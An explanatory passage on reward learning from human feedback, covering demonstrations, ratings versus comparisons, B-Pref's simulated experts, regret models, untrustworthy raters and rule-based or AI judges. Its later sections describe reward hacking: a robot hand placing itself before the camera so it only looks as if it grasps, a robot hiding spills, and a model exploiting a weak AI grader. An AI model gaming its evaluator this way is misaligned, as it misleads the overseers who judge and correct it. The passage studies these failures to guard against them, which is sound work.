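An agent that only copies demonstrations struggles in situations they don't cover. If the person never spills, the robot has no example of what to do after a spill. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrations, and trains the agent on that. Wirth and colleagues point out that the expert supplies all the trajectories in this setting, so the agent gets no feedback on anything new and can't improve on the demonstrations. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, recommends demonstrations for tasks that people already know how to solve, because demonstrations leave little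 room for new solutions. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite methods that rank several demonstrations and extrapolate from the ranking to behaviour better than any of them, though whoever does the ranking is also acting as a judge.

A scorer doesn't need to be able to do the task but has to use the same scale for the first trip and the thousandth. Wirth and colleagues doubt that people can reliably convey the extra information a score contains.

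An adviser adds to a reward that already exists. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated off-road robot this way. For 350 pairs of clips, people picked the better one and ticked their reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A neural network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons, and the robot then maximised

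$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \hat r_{\text{human}}$$

With λ = 0.2, the robot reached its goal in 77.5% of test runs, compared with 67.5% with the task reward alone, and its paths were slightly shorter. The tests covered only four scenes. The designer also has to choose λ, which sets how much task reward the robot gives up for behaviour that people like.

Judging a behaviour takes less expertise than demonstrating it or writing a reward for it. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged robot, and few people could write a reward for one, but almost anyone can recognise one. The agent can therefore become much better at the task than the judge. However, it can't reliably improve in ways the judge doesn't notice, because the judge's answers then don't favour the better behaviour.

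### Judging an action and judging an outcome

Wirth and colleagues consider actions the hardest for an expert to compare, states slightly easier, and trajectories the easiest. To compare two actions, the expert has to predict where each leads. To compare two states, the expert doesn't have to weigh individual actions but still has to estimate how well things will go from there. With complete trajectories, the expert can already see the outcomes.

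For the glass robot, which action is better depends on what the robot does next. Under the designer's numbers, a quick first step that spills water beats a careful one only if the robot then hurries to the table. An expert who doesn't know which policy will follow can't answer correctly, even if they know the task well. If the program shows the rest of each trip, the expert only has to check the floor for water and count the steps.

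This advantage shrinks when the program shows short clips. A clip of one or two seconds rarely includes the outcome, so the expert must again predict it. The missing outcome probably matters little for a robot learning to walk, because a stumble is visible at once, but a lot in a game such as *Qbert*, where people found the clips confusing. Longer clips show more of the outcome, but they take more of the expert's time and make credit assignment harder.

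### Is comparing easier than scoring?

In theory, scores should contain at least as much information as comparisons, because scores can be ranked afterwards. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether this holds for people. They ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each. They randomly assigned each worker either to give a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph, or to pick the item with the larger number in each pair. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

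| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
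| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

In all seven tasks, people made fewer errors and took less time when they compared items than when they gave each one a number. When they estimated distances between cities, the order implied by their numbers was barely better than chance. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare items by first scoring each one in their heads. The times are for whole tasks, though, and each comparison covers two items, so some of the time saved may come from giving fewer answers. The tagline and search-result tasks had no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers.

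Comparisons aren't necessarily better just because they produce fewer errors per answer, since each one provides only one bit of information. Shah and colleagues also analysed how accurately each method recovers the underlying numbers. They found that, for a given number of answers, comparisons are more accurate only if their noise is low enough. They therefore advise first trying both methods on a few items with known answers. For the robot, a designer could film trips with measured amounts of spilled water and check which kind of question recovers the correct order more accurately.

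None of the seven tasks involves an agent's behaviour, but White and colleagues studied ratings of it. In their method, a person sees one clip at a time and puts it into one of several classes, such as "bad", "ok" and "good". They argue that comparisons leave out important information, because a person who sees two terrible clips can say which is worse but not that both are terrible. Early in training, when every trip ends with a dropped glass, the expert would want to say that both are terrible.

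Their method also deals with the problem that some people grade more harshly than others. If a person calls 70% of the clips bad, it draws the line between "bad" and "good" so that the 70% with the lowest predicted returns fall below it. With predicted returns R rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and class i lying between the boundaries bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁, the probability of a rating is

$$\Pr(\text{class } i) = \frac{e^{-k(R-b_i)(R-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-b_j)(R-b_{j+1})}}$$

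The number k reflects how consistent the person is. With two classes, a boundary at 0.7 and k = 10, a clip with R = 0.8 has a 73% chance of a "good" rating. The algorithm adjusts the learned reward to make the ratings people gave as probable as possible.

In simulations with 1,000 queries for a two-legged walker, ratings with five or six classes beat comparisons. With 2,000 queries for a four-legged robot, ratings with two or three classes did, and adding more made the results worse. These tests favour ratings in one respect, since the simulated rater always applied the same scale. White and colleagues also had people use both methods, and the participants found rating less demanding, discouraging and frustrating than comparing. This contradicts the usual claim that comparing is easier. A rating requires watching one clip instead of two, which may outweigh the trouble of choosing a grade.

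Later studies also give a mixed picture:

- *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) had people watch videos of an assistive robot for users with paralysis. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 queries, but participants finished only about 41 before a 30-minute limit, at roughly 44 seconds each, and became severely fatigued.
- *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) compared pairwise choices with a method in which people set exact limits on sliders. People found the sliders more demanding but got significantly better results with them.
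- *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trained agents on ratings from eight people. They often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, which a simulated rater would not do. Even so, the agents performed only slightly worse than with simulated ratings.
- *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) let expert users compare groups of behaviours instead of pairs. Their error rate was 10.8%, against 12.8% for pairs, and all but one of them gave more preferences in groups.

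The first result is due more to asking about every pair than to using comparisons, because a good rule for choosing queries would have asked about far fewer. But 44 seconds is about ten times as long as contractors needed for a pair of clips in 2017, so comparisons aren't as quick in every task as they were in those experiments.

Ratings and comparisons also suit different stages. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies how to find the best few items in a large pool. A few ratings are enough to tell roughly how good an item is, but not to separate items of similar quality. Comparisons can separate similar items, but early on many pairs are useless to compare, such as the two worst items. The paper's algorithm can therefore begin mostly with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and move towards comparisons of the leading candidates. With 100 trips by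 the glass robot, an expert could rate each one and then compare every pair of the best ten. That takes 145 answers instead of the 4,950 needed to compare all pairs. In simulations, the method beat the few existing alternatives, but simulations can't test whether people find the mixture convenient.

People order things more accurately when they compare them directly, at least in the crowd tasks. They don't always find comparing easier, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than the usual one. With ratings, people can also indicate that both options are bad.

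### Simulated experts and B-Pref

Most researchers avoid the expense of real experts by using simulated ones, which in early work never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered this unrealistic and designed a set of fallible simulated experts for testing algorithms. For a pair of clips, the program goes through four steps:

1. If neither clip's return reaches a minimum, it skips the query.
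2. If the two returns are almost equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a winner at random, with probabilities that depend on the rewards.
4. With probability ε, it reverses its answer.

The probability in the third step follows the Bradley–Terry model with two additions. For clips σ¹ and σ⁰ of H steps each,

$$\Pr(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^0_t, a^0_t)\right)}$$

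The number β measures how consistently the program picks the better clip. At β = 0 the program answers at random, and as β grows it approaches the perfect expert. With β = 1 and two clips whose returns differ by one point, the program picks the better clip 73% of the time.

Here the discount γ gives less weight to the beginning of the clip, as if the expert mostly remembered the end, whereas in the return it gives less weight to later rewards. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. A spill worth −5 counts in full on the last step but subtracts less than 0.03 points on the first.

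Lee and colleagues tested one flaw at a time:

| Simulated expert | How it differs from the perfect one |
|---|---|
| Random | β = 1, so close pairs often get the wrong answer |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers, however obvious |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9, so the end of the clip dominates |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips score below 10% of the current policy's average for a clip of that length |
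| Tying | Declares a tie if the scores differ by less than that amount |

They trained agents on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, using PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method, with ten runs each. PEBBLE did better in most environments. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying experts, but often did badly with the random and mistaken ones. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, ties and skipped queries led to better results than an expert who always picked a winner. This makes sense, because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips makes the algorithm treat a tiny difference as a real preference.

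The mistaken expert's 10% error rate is close to the 12.8% rate of the expert users who compared pairs, so the weakness it exposed is probably not due to an unrealistically high error rate. Lee and colleagues tried a common remedy, treating each answer as 95% certain instead of 100%, but it hardly helped. On the four-legged robot, they also found that asking about pairs on which the learned reward was uncertain worked better than asking about random pairs, even though more of those queries ended in ties.

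B-Pref's simulated experts can make mistakes, but they all answer from a hidden numeric reward. The experiments therefore assume that such a reward exists, even though preferences were supposed to make one unnecessary. A designer who had a good numeric reward could train on it directly, and without one the simulated expert has no basis for its answers. The simulated expert also never treats two good trips as incomparable, never has circular preferences, and never bases an answer on anything the reward leaves out. It skips a query only when both clips are bad, not when each trip is better on a different criterion.

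Simulated experts are still useful for checking whether an algorithm can recover a reward at all, and how many answers it needs under known conditions. An algorithm that fails with a simulated expert will probably fail with a person too. Success with a simulated expert is weaker evidence of how the algorithm will do with people. Akrour notes that most benchmarks rely on simulated users, although researchers know little about how well these match real ones.

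### What a choice expresses

Even a careful expert may answer a different question from the one the algorithm assumes. Most methods assume that people add up the rewards they see in a clip and prefer the larger sum, which Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, call the *partial-return model*. The alternative is the *regret model* behind contrastive preference learning, in which people prefer the clip whose actions come closest to the best possible decisions. The two can disagree about the same pair:

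| Clip of two steps | Sum of rewards | Return lost compared with the best decisions |
|---|---|---|
| With a full glass and ten tiles to go, the robot takes two quick steps and spills | −7 | 0 |
| With water already spilled and six tiles to go, the robot takes two careful steps | −2 | 2 |

Hurrying from the start is the best policy under the designer's original numbers, so the first clip contains no mistake. In the second clip, nothing was left to protect, so the careful steps wasted time. An expert who adds up rewards prefers the second clip by five points, while one who judges by regret prefers the first by two.

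Knox and other researchers proposed the regret model in 2022 and reported that it predicted people's choices better than partial return. People's preference for progress in the racing game *Enduro* also suggests that they don't judge clips by partial return alone, because clips without a scored point would have tied if compared by the sum of the game's rewards.

But the regret model assumes that the expert knows more. To see the waste in the second clip, the expert has to know that a partly empty glass no longer spills when the robot hurries. Someone who doesn't know this sees two sensible, careful steps. So the expert again needs some of the foresight that comparing trajectories was supposed to make unnecessary.

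Lin and Brown explain that an agent that maximises the learned reward can still find the best policy even if people judge by regret and the algorithm fits sums of rewards. Another option is to give people instructions that change how they turn what they want into a choice, without changing what they want. According to Akrour, the experimenters in 2017 insisted that people judge the agent's actions in a clip and not the situation it was in, such as the number of lives left in a game.

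### Behaviour that only looks right

The flawed experts that B-Pref simulates still have a full view of what happened, but a real expert sees only a video. In OpenAI's 2017 work on human comparisons, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People preferred those clips because they looked like successful grasps.

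The agent can learn this without intending to deceive anyone. It tries many movements, some happen to look like a grasp from the camera's position, and people's answers reinforce those movements. The glass robot could likewise learn to turn its back to the camera whenever it spills.

New queries to the expert can correct a learned reward that the agent exploits, but here they only strengthen the behaviour, because the expert approves of it. Making the learned reward more accurate doesn't help either, because it then predicts the expert's approval better.

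The model of an imperfect rater by Agnihotri and colleagues helps to explain why extra answers don't solve this. Besides the consistency β, it includes a number λ for how well the rater knows the true reward. If θ is the list of weights in the true reward, the rater answers from an estimate

$$\vartheta \sim N\!\left(\theta,\; \tfrac{1}{\lambda^2} I\right)$$

where I is the identity matrix, so each weight has its own independent error with a standard deviation of 1/λ. Asking the same rater more questions averages out the carelessness that β describes, but the answers then point ever more clearly to the mistaken estimate ϑ. A hidden spill is worse still, because the rater's error is no longer random. It depends on the agent's behaviour, and training favours the behaviour that produces it.

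The remedy is to show the expert more. A second camera would expose the robot hand, and a scale under the glass would expose the spill. The study with videos of an assistive robot showed each movement from above and from the user's viewpoint. But someone has to guess in advance what the expert might otherwise miss, which resembles designing a good reward. Showing the expert enough also gets harder as tasks become more complex. A lay person comparing two medical answers can tell which sounds more confident but may be unable to tell which is right.

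### Experts who disagree or mislead

When answers come from many people, some are careful, some click at random, and some consistently favour the wrong clip. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each expert k a trust value αₖ and fit it together with the learned reward R:

$$\Pr(\text{expert } k \text{ prefers } \tau_1 \text{ to } \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k\left(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\right)}}$$

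Suppose the careful trip A scores two points higher than the hurried trip B. An expert with a trust value of 1 picks A 88% of the time, an expert with a value of 0 picks it 50% of the time, and one with a value of −1 picks it 12% of the time. If the expert with a value of −1 picks B, the algorithm counts the answer as evidence for A. This makes a consistently wrong expert as useful as a consistently right one, whereas a method that only filters out bad answers would discard all of this expert's answers. The method doesn't need different experts to answer the same queries.

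Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the formula's probabilities unchanged. If three experts are honest and two are misleading, their answers therefore fit a reward for carrying the glass safely, with positive trust in the three and negative trust in the two. They fit a reward for dropping it equally well if the trust values are also reversed. Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in everyone, so the larger group determines which sign the method learns. In their synthetic tests, the method learned the correct sign in about 99% of the settings with a reliable majority. On four simulated control tasks with misleading experts, it learned good policies, while the performance of PEBBLE, which weights all experts equally, collapsed.

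However, an expert with different wishes can look the same as a misleading one. Suppose most people want a dry floor and one person is in a hurry. If most queries compare careful trips with quick ones, that person's trust value may become negative. The algorithm would then treat a wish for speed as evidence that slower is better. When the answers reflect real disagreement, a designer needs a way to keep minority views separate. Hosseini and colleagues describe an earlier method, Crowd-PrefRL, that can identify such views, but in its tests every user answered every query.

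Other methods account for experts who may be good at some questions and bad at others. Hosseini and colleagues cite work by Daniels and others on expertise that depends on the situation, and work by Barnett and others on choosing which expert to ask. Both groups assumed that each expert's skill was already known, so their algorithms did not have to estimate it from the answers, which is harder.

Lin and Brown assume that each person in a varied crowd has a reward with two parts, an individual part and a shared penalty of K for anything unsafe. If K is large enough, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, whatever else they want. For trajectories of L steps, K must exceed 2L times the largest individual reward for a single step. With ten steps and individual rewards of at most one point per step, a penalty above 20 is enough. A reward fitted to unlimited answers from such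 a crowd then ranks all safe trajectories above all unsafe ones.

A learned reward also reflects the preferences of whoever answers most. Lin and Brown showed this with a crowd in which the users who shared one goal contributed ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward still favoured safe behaviour, but it overrated whatever served the majority's goal. If a designer added this reward to the reward for a new task, the robot would also pursue goals unrelated to that task. Lin and Brown's method instead learns a set of skills from the crowd's preferences, each of which already reflects the shared concern for safety, and trains a second policy to combine them for the new task. In simulations, this greatly reduced unsafe behaviour, with task performance close to that of methods that had access to the true safety signal.

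A crowd also makes personal preferences harder to learn. Akrour points out that the 2017 experiments spread their thousands of comparisons over several people, which defeats the purpose if the agent should suit one user. He estimates that current neural-network methods need at least 500 answers, which is probably too many for one of his own projects, an agent that would advise farmers on watering and fertilising crops.

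### Rules and AI models in place of people

A program can also replace the expert during real training, and not just in tests. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, did this for a robot that moves through a crowd of pedestrians. Their program compares two recorded clips by fixed rules:

1. If the robot collides with someone in only one of the clips, the other clip gets 90% of the preference.
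2. Otherwise, the clip with more progress towards the goal gets about 70%.
3. The share of time that the robot spends too close to pedestrians shifts that 70% up or down.

The algorithm learns a reward from these percentages and trains the robot on it. Chen and colleagues report consistent improvements over existing methods on standard navigation measures. They also tested the robot among real people.

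The rules avoid human fatigue and inconsistency, but they bring back reward design in another form, because someone has to choose their order, the 90%, the 70% and the limit on the shift in the third rule. The formula keeps that shift below 8 percentage points. If the robot makes slightly more progress in one clip but spends all of it too close to pedestrians, that clip still gets about 62% of the preference over one where the robot never gets too close. A pedestrian would probably choose the second clip. Good results on collisions and travel time also don't show that the rules agree with people about what is polite.

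An AI model can judge things that are hard to put into rules, such as the quality of a text. Designers can measure how often it agrees with people to decide how far to trust it, but people also disagree with each other. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, workers' choices conflicted 22% of the time for search results and 29% of the time for taglines. On questions of taste like these, an AI judge that agrees with a person three times out of four may do about as well as another person.

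Agreement at that level still isn't enough if the errors follow a pattern. The weak AI grader of medical and science answers agreed with its reference panel in more than three-quarters of cases, but the trained model still exploited it. Designers usually measure agreement on ordinary behaviour, while training moves the agent towards whatever the judge overrates. They therefore have to keep measuring agreement against fresh human judgements of the agent's latest behaviour.
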